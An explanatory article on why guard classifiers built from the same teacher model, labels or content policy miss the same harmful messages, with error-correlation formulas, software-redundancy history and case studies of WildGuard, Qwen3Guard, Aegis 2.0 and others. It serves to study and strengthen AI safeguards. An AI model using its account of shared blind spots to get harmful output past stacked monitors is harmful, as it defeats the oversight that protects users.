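# How guard classifiers inherit blind spots from shared training data, labels and content policies

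## What guard classifiers learn from, and what a shared blind spot is

A guard classifier, or guard, is a model that judges whether a message to or from a language model breaks a content policy, which is a written set of rules and harm categories. Some developers call this policy a constitution or a taxonomy. Chatbot companies put guards around the language model (the protected model) to block or flag harmful material that its own safety training does not stop.

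An input guard checks the user's prompt before the protected model answers, and an output guard checks the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes another arrangement, used at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. An exchange classifier judges the answer together with the prompt, because some answers look harmless on their own. Developers often use several safeguards at once, and the full set around one model is called a stack.

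Developers stack guards because one may catch what another misses. Dung and Mai (2025) calculate the two extremes in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, using ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if their failures coincide perfectly, in which case nine of them add no protection. Dung and Mai are writing about alignment techniques in general, but the same calculation applies to guards. The benefit of stacking guards therefore depends on how much their mistakes overlap, which depends partly on what each guard learned from.

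A guard learns from example inputs, from labels that mark each example as safe or harmful, and from the content policy behind the labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the traditional method, in which developers collect thousands of examples, label them under a policy fixed in advance, and train a classifier on them. The classifier "never actually sees the safety policy". It infers the rule from what the harmful examples have in common, so it also learns labeling mistakes that are repeated often enough.

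People label the training data in older systems, but in many newer ones a language model, the teacher, writes the examples, labels them or does both, and the guard is its student. In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), staff start from a constitution that lists allowed and forbidden classes of content (it allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas). With Claude's help they generate synthetic data, meaning prompts and answers written by a model, across all those classes. They translate and restyle this data for variety, then train input and output guards on it and on a set of harmless queries from a contractor. *BARRED* (2026) goes further by having models write borderline examples from a task specification and then debate whether each label is right. A guard of only 3 billion parameters trained on the resulting data matched or beat much larger models on four tasks, which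 explains the method's appeal. But because models both write the examples and check the labels, a gap in the specification can pass into the examples, the labels and the guard without a person noticing.

Some guards take the policy as an input each time they run, so a developer can change the rules without retraining. They were still a minority in late 2025. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven guards and found that only three deliberately supported user-supplied policies. Such guards still need labels to learn how to apply a policy. OpenAI trained its internal version by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgments.

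### Three ways to miss the same bad advice

Suppose a household-advice assistant tells someone to scrub a stained toilet with bleach and an acid descaler together, for extra strength. The mixture gives off chlorine gas. If a guard classifier passes this answer as safe, the mistake can come from its training data, its labels or its content policy.

A policy error occurs when the policy omits the harm. For example, a policy might forbid instructions for weapons and for poisoning people but have no category for dangerous advice given in good faith. A careful teacher would then label the cleaning tip "safe", which is correct under the policy, and the guard would learn that label perfectly.

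A label error arises when the policy forbids advice that exposes people to toxic fumes but the teacher marks the tip "safe", perhaps because it reads like an ordinary cleaning tip. Human labellers also make such mistakes. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022), an account of an early moderation system at OpenAI, describes a team that rewrote its labelling instructions with many borderline examples and audited the labels category by category, and still called mistakes in the data "unavoidable". *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) tested 57 rules by asking judge models whether a scenario broke a given rule, five times with only that rule in the prompt and five times with the full set of rules. The models tended to report violations less often with the full set. Unless another rule in the set creates an exception,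 the answer should not change, so at least one of two conflicting judgments is a label error. A teacher that labels with a long policy in its prompt may therefore lean towards "safe".

In a learning error, the policy and the labels are both right, but the guard fails to learn them. For example, if nearly all the harmful examples contained the word "bleach", the guard might pass the tip when it names a brand instead. Chance also contributes to these errors. Chakrabarti and colleagues cite work by Gomez and colleagues in which changing only the random seed, the number that starts off the training process, changed a moderation model's decisions.

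Now let the developer add another guard with a different architecture, trained on the same examples, labels and policy.

| Error | What went wrong with the cleaning tip | Can a different architecture correct it? | What else could |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy error | No category covers it | No | A policy that names the harm |
| Label error | The teacher marked it "safe" | Rarely, if the teacher errs this way consistently | Another teacher, or human checks |
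| Learning error | The guard did not pick up a correct label | Often | More varied examples |

A scattered labelling error may have little effect on the added guard because the correct labels around it outweigh it, but the guard will learn a consistent error like any other pattern. A new architecture helps most with learning errors when they came from the old guard's own structure or from chance. But a shared dataset can cause a blind spot even if the teacher labelled every example correctly. For example, if the dataset contains no brand names, both guards may fail on brand names.

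A blind spot is a recognisable kind of input, such as friendly advice that happens to be dangerous, on which a guard errs systematically rather than once by chance. The blind spot is shared when two guards have it, and inherited when they have it because of a teacher, dataset, label set or content policy that both were built from.

### Judging against the policy or against the harm

Passing the cleaning tip is correct under the written policy, which has no category for it, but it is a serious error judged by the policy's purpose, which is presumably to keep people from harm.

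Social media companies met this problem before developers of guard classifiers did. The Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions by Instagram's owner, Meta, examined one case in *Iranian Make-Up Video for a Child Marriage*. The Instagram video shows a beautician preparing a 14-year-old girl for her wedding. It drew about 10.9 million views, and 203 users reported it over a month, but repeated rounds of human review found no violation. Meta eventually removed it under what it calls the "spirit of the policy", saying that its written rules did not specifically prohibit support for child marriage. If so, the reviewers had applied the rules correctly and the policy had a gap. The Board disagreed. It found that the rule against facilitating forced marriage already covered a beautician's services, and that Meta had misapplied it because its internal guidance defined "facilitation" too narrowly,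 as transporting, transferring or harbouring victims. The Board also found the public wording unclear and asked Meta to state there that forced marriage includes child marriage.

So one competent reader can call a miss a policy error while another calls the same miss something close to a label error. The distinction matters because the two errors need different repairs. Relabelling alone would not have fixed this miss, since a new labeller following the same narrow guidance would have passed the video again.

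Rules can also prohibit harmless content. In *Sri Lanka pharmaceuticals* (2023), the Oversight Board upheld Meta's decision to leave up a post asking for donated medicines during the country's financial crisis. The decision relied on the same "spirit of the policy" allowance, which covers content when a strict reading of the policy would go against its intent. A guard that applies such a rule literally raises a false alarm, meaning it flags harmless content as harmful.

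At Meta, only internal teams, not ordinary moderators, can invoke the spirit of the policy, and only after a case reaches them. Chakrabarti and colleagues explain that companies write frontline policies as black-and-white codes so that thousands of reviewers will decide alike, and largely forbid those reviewers to use discretion. Classifiers trained to predict the reviewers' decisions inherit the code and its gaps.

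A language model acting as teacher may be less literal than that. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) found that both a rule's text and its purpose shaped language models' judgments of whether someone had broken it, although the models leaned towards the text on one set of test cases. A teacher might therefore label the cleaning tip harmful under a policy that never mentions it. That label would be wrong under the policy but right if the standard were harm. This is weak evidence about guards, because the test cases were short stories about rules and not guard training data.

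A guard should be tested against both the written policy and the harm the policy was meant to prevent, because the two tests expose different errors. Comparison with the written policy exposes label errors and learning errors, but it cannot expose a policy error, since a test set labelled under the same policy has the same omission. A test set labelled by the same teacher also hides that teacher's label errors. In another field, software that estimates where a person is looking, *Training Lightweight Gaze Models without Target Gaze Annotation* (2026) warns that a student can fit its teacher well and still be a poor model, and recommends measuring error on annotated data, even if the sample is small. For guards, preventing harm is the standard that ultimately matters, but it is harder to apply because people who agree on what a rule states may disagree about what is harmful.

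### How two guards' misses combine

Give guard A a miss rate of p1 and guard B a miss rate of p2, each measured on the same set of harmful inputs. The joint miss rate is the share of those inputs that both guards miss. It has an exact formula, which Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, state for pairs of safeguards under attack:

joint miss rate = p1·p2 + phi·√(p1(1−p1)·p2(1−p2))

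For each guard, an input scores 1 if the guard misses it and 0 if the guard catches it. The joint miss rate is the average of the product of the two guards' scores. This equals the product of their averages, p1·p2, plus their covariance, which measures how far the scores rise and fall together. The covariance is the correlation, phi, multiplied by the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of a 0-or-1 score with average p is √(p(1−p)).

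Phi is 0 when the guards' misses are independent and positive when the guards tend to miss the same inputs. Suppose guards A and B each miss 10% of harmful inputs. If their misses are independent, both guards miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. With a phi of 0.4, both miss 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.09, or 4.6%, so nearly five times as much harmful content gets through even though each guard's own miss rate is the same. Guard B is still worth having because it stops 54% of what guard A misses, but it would stop 90% if the misses were independent.

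Phi can reach 1 only when the two guards' miss rates are equal, so comparing it across pairs with different miss rates is risky. Suppose guard A misses 10%, guard B misses 2%, and A misses every input that B misses. A then catches nothing that B doesn't, yet phi is only about 0.43. The formula also can't be extended to larger stacks by combining pairwise figures, because three or more guards require a direct count of joint misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed add that the formula holds only when both safeguards judge the same input in parallel, so it doesn't apply when one safeguard rewrites the prompt before the next one runs.

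If either guard can block a message, a harmful message gets through only when both guards miss it, but a harmless one is blocked when either guard flags it. Medical statisticians see the same pattern when they combine two tests for one disease. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) shows that when one positive result is enough for a diagnosis, positively correlated errors lead to more missed cases and fewer false alarms than independent errors would. If both results must be positive, they lead to fewer missed cases and more false alarms. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a sheep disease, gives formulas with a covariance term for both cases. The figures below apply those formulas to two guards that each miss 10% of harmful inputs and flag 10% of harmless ones.

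| Blocking rule | Error | Independent | Phi of 0.4 | Perfectly correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either guard can block | Joint misses | 1% | 4.6% | 10% |
| Either guard can block | False alarms | 19% | 15.4% | 10% |
| Both guards must agree | Misses | 19% | 15.4% | 10% |
| Both guards must agree | False alarms | 1% | 4.6% | 10% |

The phi for false alarms is separate from the phi for misses, and researchers have to measure it on harmless inputs. Alotaibi and Ahmed did so with 100 harmless prompts for a stack of seven safeguards, only one of them a guard classifier. If the safeguards had refused independently, they would have blocked 81% of the prompts. Run separately, they refused many of the same prompts, so their combined refusals covered only 60%. But the assembled stack refused 83%, because two of the safeguards changed how the protected model generated its answer and so caused refusals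 that no safeguard produced alone, an effect unrelated to correlation.

The "both must agree" rows matter because some production systems work that way. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a probe, a small classifier that takes little compute and reads the protected model's internal activations. The probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. Because a flag from the probe escalates an exchange rather than blocking it, the system can tolerate many false alarms from the probe, but not many misses, since the stronger classifier never examines what the probe lets through. In an earlier version of this cascade, Cunningham and colleagues set the first-stage threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of their internal attack examples, which sent about a tenth of traffic to the second stage. Correlated misses from inherited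 blind spots do less damage in such a cascade than in a stack where either guard can block.

The effect of a shared source on phi can be estimated by comparing guards that share a source with guards of similar accuracy that do not, on the same inputs. A positive phi alone is not evidence of such an effect, because some inputs are hard for any guard. If guards that each miss 10% had a phi of 0.2 when unrelated and 0.4 when they had a common teacher, the common teacher would raise the joint miss rate by 1.8 points, from 2.8% to 4.6%.

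## Why classifiers built from one source should fail together

Engineers dealt with shared mistakes long before guard classifiers existed. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from one specification, and a computer runs every version on each input and uses the majority answer. The method relies on the teams making different mistakes. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that versions tend to fail together even if the teams work independently, because some inputs are harder than others.

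### Uneven difficulty

Take all the versions of a program that programmers might write, and let θ(x) be the share of them that fail on input x. This share is the input's difficulty, and it is also the chance that a randomly chosen version fails there. If an engineer picks two versions at random, both fail on input x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs that the system will meet gives

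P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

Here E is the average over inputs, and Var(θ) is the variance, which measures how much difficulty changes from one input to another. E[θ] is the average failure rate of a single version, so two versions that failed independently would both fail at a rate of E[θ]². The variance is positive unless every input is equally difficult, so any variation in difficulty adds joint failures.

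Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two similar coins, each of which lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time. If the results were independent, both coins would land tails 25% of the time, but they actually do so 26% of the time (0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6²). A tail on one coin is evidence that the second condition holds, which makes a tail on the other more likely even though neither coin affects the other.

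The gap can be far larger when failures are rare, so a low failure rate is not evidence of independence. Eckhardt and Lee constructed a hypothetical population of program versions in which almost 99% of inputs cause no failures, no input causes more than a tenth of the versions to fail, and the average version fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. Two of these versions would fail together about 145 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. An engineer who assumed independence would calculate that a majority vote needs five versions to get its failure rate below one in a billion, but it needs seventeen.

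The result is an average over many possible pairs, so two particular versions could still fail on entirely different inputs.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that come from different development methods. Each method now has its own difficulty function, θA or θB, and the chance that both versions fail is

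E[θA·θB] = E[θA]·E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance, unlike the variance, can be negative. Suppose the second coin's probabilities are reversed, with tails at 0.6 under the first condition and 0.4 under the second. Two tails then come up 24% of the time, less often than if the coins were independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), an analysis of AI systems that write, defend and test software, gives a condition under which the covariance cannot be negative: the same underlying difficulty makes inputs harder for both methods. For two methods to fail together less often than independent ones would, the second must do well on the inputs that the first tends to get wrong.

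Engineers have tried to keep separately built programs from failing together by giving teams different programming languages or tools. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) reviewed the industrial record and found too little published data to judge how much this helped. Airbus used diverse software on several aircraft. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because it would have restricted the conversations in which engineers catch mistakes in the requirements.

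### Twenty-seven programs and a dispute

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption on a large scale. They gave one specification to students at two universities, in Virginia and California, and told them not to discuss it. The program had to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each of the 27 programs first had to pass 200 random test cases, with a different set for each program so that the screening would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million random cases and compared the output with that of a reference program.

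Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of cases. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 or so expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. On two of those cases, eight programs failed together. Programs from Virginia failed alongside programs from California, so being taught in the same classroom cannot explain the overlap. Some programmers made the same mistake. For example, more than one checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also means a straight line.

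Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and some of his former students criticized the experiment, calling the programming casual, the testing inadequate and the problem too small to allow much diversity. They also cited their own study at UCLA, in which the team removed 82 faults from six versions before acceptance and found only one identical pair. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that their students had tested the programs before submitting them, and that the programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. They also argued that the UCLA team was wrong to count identical faults, because faults that look unrelated, sometimes in quite different parts of two programs, can still make both programs fail on the same input. The UCLA papers did not report a test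 of whether failures coincided.

Knight and Leveson chose which criticisms to quote, so their account of the dispute is partial. However, they also cite a later experiment led by NASA, which Eckhardt and colleagues describe in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. It used 20 programs from four universities. By Knight and Leveson's account, one of their critics was on the team, and the experiment also led to the rejection of the assumption that programs fail independently. The distinction between faults and failures matters for guards too, because two guards can be quite different inside and still miss the same message.

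### The same test with language models

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) used language models instead of students. It gave the original missile specification to five coding tools running 23 models and asked for programs in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200-case screening. On a million random cases, at least two programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent.

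Most of the faulty programs made the same geometrical mistake. The specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many measured the circle that passes through all three points. For a long, flat triangle, that circle is much larger than the smallest circle that contains the triangle. Changing the tool did little to prevent the mistake. When both programs in a pair failed at least once, they failed on exactly the same inputs in 34 of 52 pairs from the same tool and 87 of 158 pairs from different tools.

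Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 cases for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. About two thirds of the possible trios never failed, but the rest failed on about 416 cases each, roughly the size of the main cluster of shared failures. Voting removed mistakes that only one program made, but when two programs in a trio shared the common mistake, almost all the failures it caused remained.

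These results fit the theory, but they cannot show whether the programs failed together because the task was difficult or because they shared a source. All 48 programs came from the same document, and Ron and colleagues list overlapping training text and related models as further possible causes. The circle problem, for example, may just be hard, or the models may all have learned the same shortcut from their training text.

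A larger study comes closer to separating the two. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) collected solutions to 224 programming-contest problems from twelve models. On ordinary tests, an average of 65.9% of pairs failed together significantly more often than independence predicts. Their prediction treats all ordinary tests of a problem as equally hard, so some of this excess is Eckhardt and Lee's variance term. The comparison between single-model and mixed-model groups is more useful. When five programs voted, single-model groups achieved 24% of the improvement that independence would have allowed, and mixed groups achieved 44%. Sharing a programming language or prompt style reduced the improvement much less. All the groups were tested on the same problems, so difficulty alone probably doesn't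 explain the gap between single-model and mixed groups.

Even so, the single-model groups gave fully correct answers slightly more often (94% versus 91%). A group's reliability depends on more than diversity, so a developer who replaces an accurate guard with a weaker but more unusual one may make the group less reliable.

### Two students of one teacher

The same algebra applies to guards if "version" becomes "guard" and "fails" becomes "misses". In an example with invented numbers, a teacher marks 5% of harmful inputs as safe, and these inputs belong to recognisable kinds. Each guard trained on the teacher's labels misses 90% of these inputs and 5% of all other harmful inputs. Within each group, the guards miss independently.

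Each guard then misses 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.25%, of harmful inputs. If the misses were independent, 0.86% of harmful inputs would get past both guards. The actual rate is 0.05 × 0.9² + 0.95 × 0.05², or 4.3%, which is five times higher and corresponds to a phi of about 0.41. Nearly all of these shared misses are inputs that the teacher mislabelled.

If a different teacher labels the second guard's training data and also marks 5% of harmful inputs as safe, each guard's miss rate stays the same. But the rate at which both guards miss the same input depends heavily on how much the two teachers' errors overlap.

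| Second guard's teacher | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|
| The same teacher | 4.3% |
| Another teacher, half of whose errors are the same | 2.5% |
| Another teacher, whose errors overlap only by chance | 0.86% |
| Another teacher, whose errors do not overlap at all | 0.68% |

The last row shows Littlewood and Miller's negative covariance, in which each guard does best on the inputs where the other does worst. A small overlap in the teachers' errors is enough to remove that advantage. If two teachers each mislabeled 5% of inputs at random, they would share a twentieth of their errors by chance. With any more overlap than that, the guards would fail together more often than independent guards.

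The general rule behind the table takes one more line of algebra. Suppose developers could choose among many teachers, and let θs(x) be the chance that a guard trained by teacher s misses input x. Difficulty, θ(x), is the average of θs(x) over all the teachers. Two guards whose teachers were picked separately and at random miss together with probability E[θ]² + Var(θ), exactly as before. Two guards with one randomly picked teacher between them have a higher joint miss rate, and the increase is

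E[Varₛ(θs)]

which is how much the chance of missing an input varies from teacher to teacher, averaged over inputs. This is the cost of sharing a teacher, over and above difficulty.

If every available teacher made the same mistakes, this term would be zero, and sharing a teacher would do no extra harm. But the shared mistakes would still be there, counted as difficulty, and a new teacher could not remove them. Sharing a teacher does the most harm when teachers differ, which is also when switching teachers helps most.

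### Which label errors a guard learns

The invented example assumes that the teacher's errors fall on recognisable kinds of input. If the teacher made the same number of errors at random, the result would be very different, because a classifier gives similar inputs similar scores and so, in effect, learns the typical label for each group of similar examples.

Suppose the training data contain 21 versions of one harmful request. If the teacher mislabels 5% of inputs at random, the chance that most of the 21 labels are wrong is about one in a billion, so the guard will probably learn the right answer. If the teacher instead labels every request of this kind as safe, all 21 labels are wrong, and the guard will learn the wrong answer just as reliably. Collecting more examples reduces the effect of random errors but increases the guard's confidence in systematic ones.

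In the example of the two guards, if random errors averaged out completely, each guard would miss 5% of harmful inputs of every kind, and 0.25% would get past both. With systematic errors, 4.3% got past both. The teacher's labels are 95% accurate on harmful inputs in both cases, so a developer can't tell from a teacher's accuracy how often guards will fail together.

Averaging out random errors works less well for rare harms. With only three examples of a request, two or more of the labels will be wrong by chance about 0.7% of the time. Large networks can also memorise individual labels. Every guard trained on the same file of teacher labels receives the same wrong ones, so guards can share even errors that began by chance.

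Guards can also acquire a common weakness from correctly labelled data. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues made a similar argument about image classifiers. Researchers already knew that a change too small for a person to see could make a classifier misread a picture, and that the same altered picture often fooled other classifiers. Ilyas and colleagues proposed that a dataset contains faint patterns that predict the labels but break under small changes, and that classifiers with different architectures learn many of the same patterns because the patterns improve their accuracy on that data. In support, they showed that a classifier trained to rely only on such patterns could still recognise ordinary pictures fairly well.

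The word "bleach" in the cleaning example is a similar fragile pattern, but only by analogy, since a guard reads text and the 2019 work concerned deliberately altered images. Ghanem lists training by a common teacher among the things that can give two models similar errors. The broader claim is that systems from one source fail together whether they write, defend or test software. Ghanem treats this as a hypothesis that nobody has yet measured across all three roles.

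### A floor under the joint miss rate

Adding guards affects policy errors and label errors differently. Suppose the content policy in the invented example omits 2% of harmful inputs and no guard flags them. The guards handle the other 98% as before. If any single guard can block a message, the joint miss rates are as follows.

| Number of guards | Independent misses, 9.25% each | One teacher | One teacher and a 2% gap in the policy |
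|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.25% | 9.25% | 11.1% |
| 2 | 0.86% | 4.3% | 6.2% |
| 3 | 0.08% | 3.7% | 5.6% |
| 10 | almost 0 | 1.7% | 3.7% |
| 100 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 2.0% |

Adding guards slowly reduces the number of teacher errors that get past all of them, because each new guard has a 10% chance of catching an input that the teacher mislabelled. Even this is optimistic, since real students of one teacher may all catch the same few inputs. Adding guards doesn't reduce the misses caused by the policy gap. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, the chance that N random guards all miss an input is E[θ^N], which falls towards the share of inputs that every possible guard misses as N grows.

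The floor holds only if no guard flags the omitted harms, and it drops with each one that a guard catches. A guard might catch some because they resemble content the policy forbids, or because the guard's teacher followed the policy's purpose instead of its text.

Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, a proposed design for safeguards around language models, turns the same idea into a limit on what a developer can promise. Let γ be the probability of a common cause that disables every guard at once, and let ε1, ε2 and so on be the guards' miss rates when it is absent and their misses are independent. Then

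joint miss rate ≤ γ + (1 − γ)·ε1·ε2·…

This bound never falls below γ, however many guards the developer adds. If γ is 2% and the target is 1%, better guards cannot bring the bound down to the target, so the developer has to reduce γ by using different suppliers, training data or policies.

The bound is cautious because it assumes every guard fails whenever the common cause is present. For the two students of one teacher, with the teacher's 5% as the common cause, the bound is 5.2%, while the actual joint miss rate is 4.3%. Eslamimehr says that guards with common training data, base models or policy taxonomies fail together, but leaves the size of γ for developers to measure.

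### The numbers the theory leaves open

The theory cannot determine how large these terms are for real guards, and the result depends heavily on them. In the teacher example, the most important invented number is the 90% share of the teacher's errors that each student repeats. If that share were 50%, the joint miss rate would fall from 4.3% to 1.5%. At 5%, the students would have inherited nothing, and the rate would be 0.25%. Experiments on whether students copy their teachers provide evidence about that share, and audits of several teachers provide evidence about how far their errors overlap. Tests on the same inputs can show how much of the correlation comes from difficulty.

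Shared failures should be easier to measure in guards than they were in aircraft software. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming independent failures at the extreme reliability such software needs, because the failures are too rare to observe. Guards with miss rates of several percent fail often enough for shared misses to be counted. Among 1,000 harmful inputs, the two students of one teacher would both miss about 43, compared with about 9 if they failed independently.

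Any such count can go out of date as developers repair their guards. Popov and Littlewood's *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions more alike. Two guards with different blind spots could become more alike if their developers keep correcting both against the same test set.

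## What developers' records show about shared sources in guards and their test sets

Two guards can inherit the same blind spot only if they share a source. The best evidence of shared sources is in developers' papers. Many of these describe who wrote a guard's training examples, who labelled them, which content policy applied, and which base model (an existing language model) the developer trained further to make the guard.

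### GPT-4's part in WildGuard

The Allen Institute for AI released the guard WildGuard in 2024. *WILDGUARD* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) lists the sources of all 86,759 items in the guard's training set. By the paper's counts, about 87% are synthetic, 11% come from earlier safety datasets written by people, and the remaining 2% are messages that real users sent to chatbots.

GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was used in most stages. It wrote harmless prompts that look harmful and helped disguise plain requests through a method called WildTeaming. Several smaller models wrote most of the responses, while GPT-4 wrote difficult ones, such as answers that comply with a request but add warnings. GPT-4 also labelled the smaller models' responses and the prompts behind them, and the team recategorised items whose labels did not match its intentions. OpenAI's moderation service labelled the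 real users' messages.

The team then asked people to label a sample of 500 items. The people's labels matched GPT-4's on 92% of items for whether the prompt was harmful, 95% for whether the response was a refusal, and 82% for whether the response was harmful. So people and GPT-4 disagreed about harm in roughly 90 of the 500 responses. GPT-4 was not necessarily wrong each time, because people often disagree with each other about response harm too. When three annotators labelled WildGuard's test set, their agreement on response harm was only moderate (a kappa of 0.50, on a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

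The audit supports the claim that GPT-4's labels were mostly good. It provides little evidence about blind spots, because Rao and colleagues report only totals, which do not show whether the ninety disagreements were scattered or concentrated on one kind of response.

Newer guards outperform WildGuard, but developers still use its dataset, WildGuardMix. A 2026 project described below took prompts from the dataset and relabeled them with another model. This replaced GPT-4's labels, but the prompts still reflected the topics GPT-4 had written about.

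### Developers that use their own models as teachers

Anthropic built its Constitutional Classifiers mostly from its own materials. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues describe how they made the synthetic data. A "helpful-only" model, trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm, wrote queries for the constitution's categories. It then wrote both harmful and harmless answers to each query, and another model filtered out accidental refusals. The team also translated and restyled this data and added attacks written by a model. The team trained its prototype guards from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and an improved version from Claude 3.5 Haiku.

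In this method, an answer seems to get its label from the instruction used to generate it, so it counts as harmful if the team asked for a harmful answer. The label is wrong whenever the model writing the answer misunderstands the category. Sharma and colleagues describe only one filter, which removes refusals but doesn't catch these misunderstandings. They leave out some details for security and may have used other checks.

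The input guard and the output guard learned from the same constitution and synthetic queries, so a gap in either source could affect both guards. But the input guard checks prompts and the output guard checks answers, so the output guard can catch a dangerous answer to a prompt that looked innocent, even if both learned the same criteria for danger. Anthropic's later exchange classifier checks both the prompt and the answer.

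Alibaba's Qwen team relied on its own models even more heavily. Its *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a training set of more than 1.19 million examples, some from people and some synthetic, but doesn't give the proportions. The team divided its content policy into detailed categories, collected a few prompts for each, and had language models write more. To get unsafe responses, it used models without safety training, such as Qwen2.5-72B-Base, because safety-trained models rarely write them. It also collected responses from Qwen and DeepSeek models that reason step by step.

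Several versions of Qwen then voted on the labels. The vote reached an F1 score above 0.9 on a set that people had labelled. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged items that are harmful with the share of harmful items that get flagged.

As with the missile programs, voting removes an error only when most of the voters don't make it. If three labellers each get 10% of items wrong and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on 2.8% of items. If all three make the same errors, the majority is still wrong on 10%. Versions of Qwen probably fall between these extremes, but the team does not report how often the versions made the same errors.

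The team next tried to clean the labels in a step it calls label distillation. It split the data in half, trained models on one half, and used them to correct the labels in the other, with Qwen3-32B as the teacher. This can fix scattered errors, but a consistent error is likely to survive because both halves contain it.

Finally, the team trained Qwen3 models to be the guards. Qwen models had also written many of the responses, labelled the data, corrected the labels and translated the examples into 15 more languages.

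### Human labels with models behind them

NVIDIA used a different approach for its Aegis 2.0 dataset. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) report in *AEGIS2.0* that twelve annotators labelled the data, with at least three labels for each item. NVIDIA presents the dataset as human-labelled, which is accurate for the prompts.

The annotators judged whole dialogues rather than individual responses, so an "unsafe" dialogue might consist of a harmful prompt and a refusal. To label the responses in these dialogues, NVIDIA used the majority vote of three models from Mistral and Google. It chose the models and their instructions by how closely the resulting labels correlated with WildGuard's. WildGuard's licence prevented NVIDIA from using WildGuard's labels directly.

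GPT-4 thus influenced Aegis 2.0 indirectly. It labelled data for WildGuard, and NVIDIA then used WildGuard's judgments to choose the models that labelled Aegis 2.0's responses. A reader who checked only which models had labelled the dataset would find none from OpenAI. The influence is weaker than direct training, because NVIDIA selected models that already tended to agree with WildGuard rather than training them to agree. If the candidates were all similar, the selection may have made little difference.

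Aegis 2.0 also shows how people can fill gaps in a content policy while they label. Annotators who found a harm outside the categories could describe it in their own words. NVIDIA turned these descriptions into nine further categories, including malware, manipulation and unauthorised advice. A model that labels from a fixed list can describe such harms only if the developer gives it a way to do so.

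In *Protect*, Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025) describe their company FutureAGI's guard of the same name, which checks text, images and audio for toxicity, sexism, privacy breaches and attempts to hijack a model with hidden instructions. The developers started with existing labels but found that many depended on keywords and ignored context, so they used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as a teacher model to relabel each item and generate an explanation. Gemini's labels differed from about 21% of the original text labels and 20% of the image labels.

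In the text data, Gemini changed 9,738 items from "Failed" to "Passed" and only 341 from "Passed" to "Failed". Many of the original flags may well have been false alarms, and the developers checked samples of the changes. But if Gemini is too lenient about some kind of message, such one-sided changes would pass that leniency on to the guard.

The developers were more cautious with images. They kept every original "Failed" label and accepted only changes that made a label stricter, which limits the errors a lenient teacher model can introduce. They generated the audio clips from the text with speech software and reused the text's labels. They then trained Protect from Gemma 3n, so its teacher and its base model both come from Google.

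### Llama Guard 3 as a teacher

A guard's outputs can also be used to train other guards. Meta released Llama Guard 3 in 2024 and has since released Llama Guard 4, but the older guard is not obsolete. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* lists an average F1 on English prompts of 79.4 for Llama Guard 3 and 75.9 for Llama Guard 4, on a scale of 0 to 100.

In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) set out to build guards small enough to run on an ordinary computer processor. They had Llama Guard 3 label about 97,000 prompts from 19 public datasets, including WildGuardMix. They then trained six student models on the labels, ranging from a simple word-frequency model to a language model with half a billion parameters.

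The team found two blind spots in the labels from its teacher model, Llama Guard 3. The model often failed to flag the privacy breach in a dataset of 1,711 made-up personal records. It also marked about 240 prompts as safe in two collections that contain only harmful requests. The team added a privacy label to all the personal records. For the harmful requests, it used a smaller version of Llama Guard 3, then the original dataset's labels, and dropped the 90 prompts that neither resolved.

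Da Cruz Filho and colleagues found both blind spots because the data's origin already determined the correct label, which is not the case for most training data. They acknowledge that the teacher's blind spots "propagate" to the students, and their corrections cover only the two they found.

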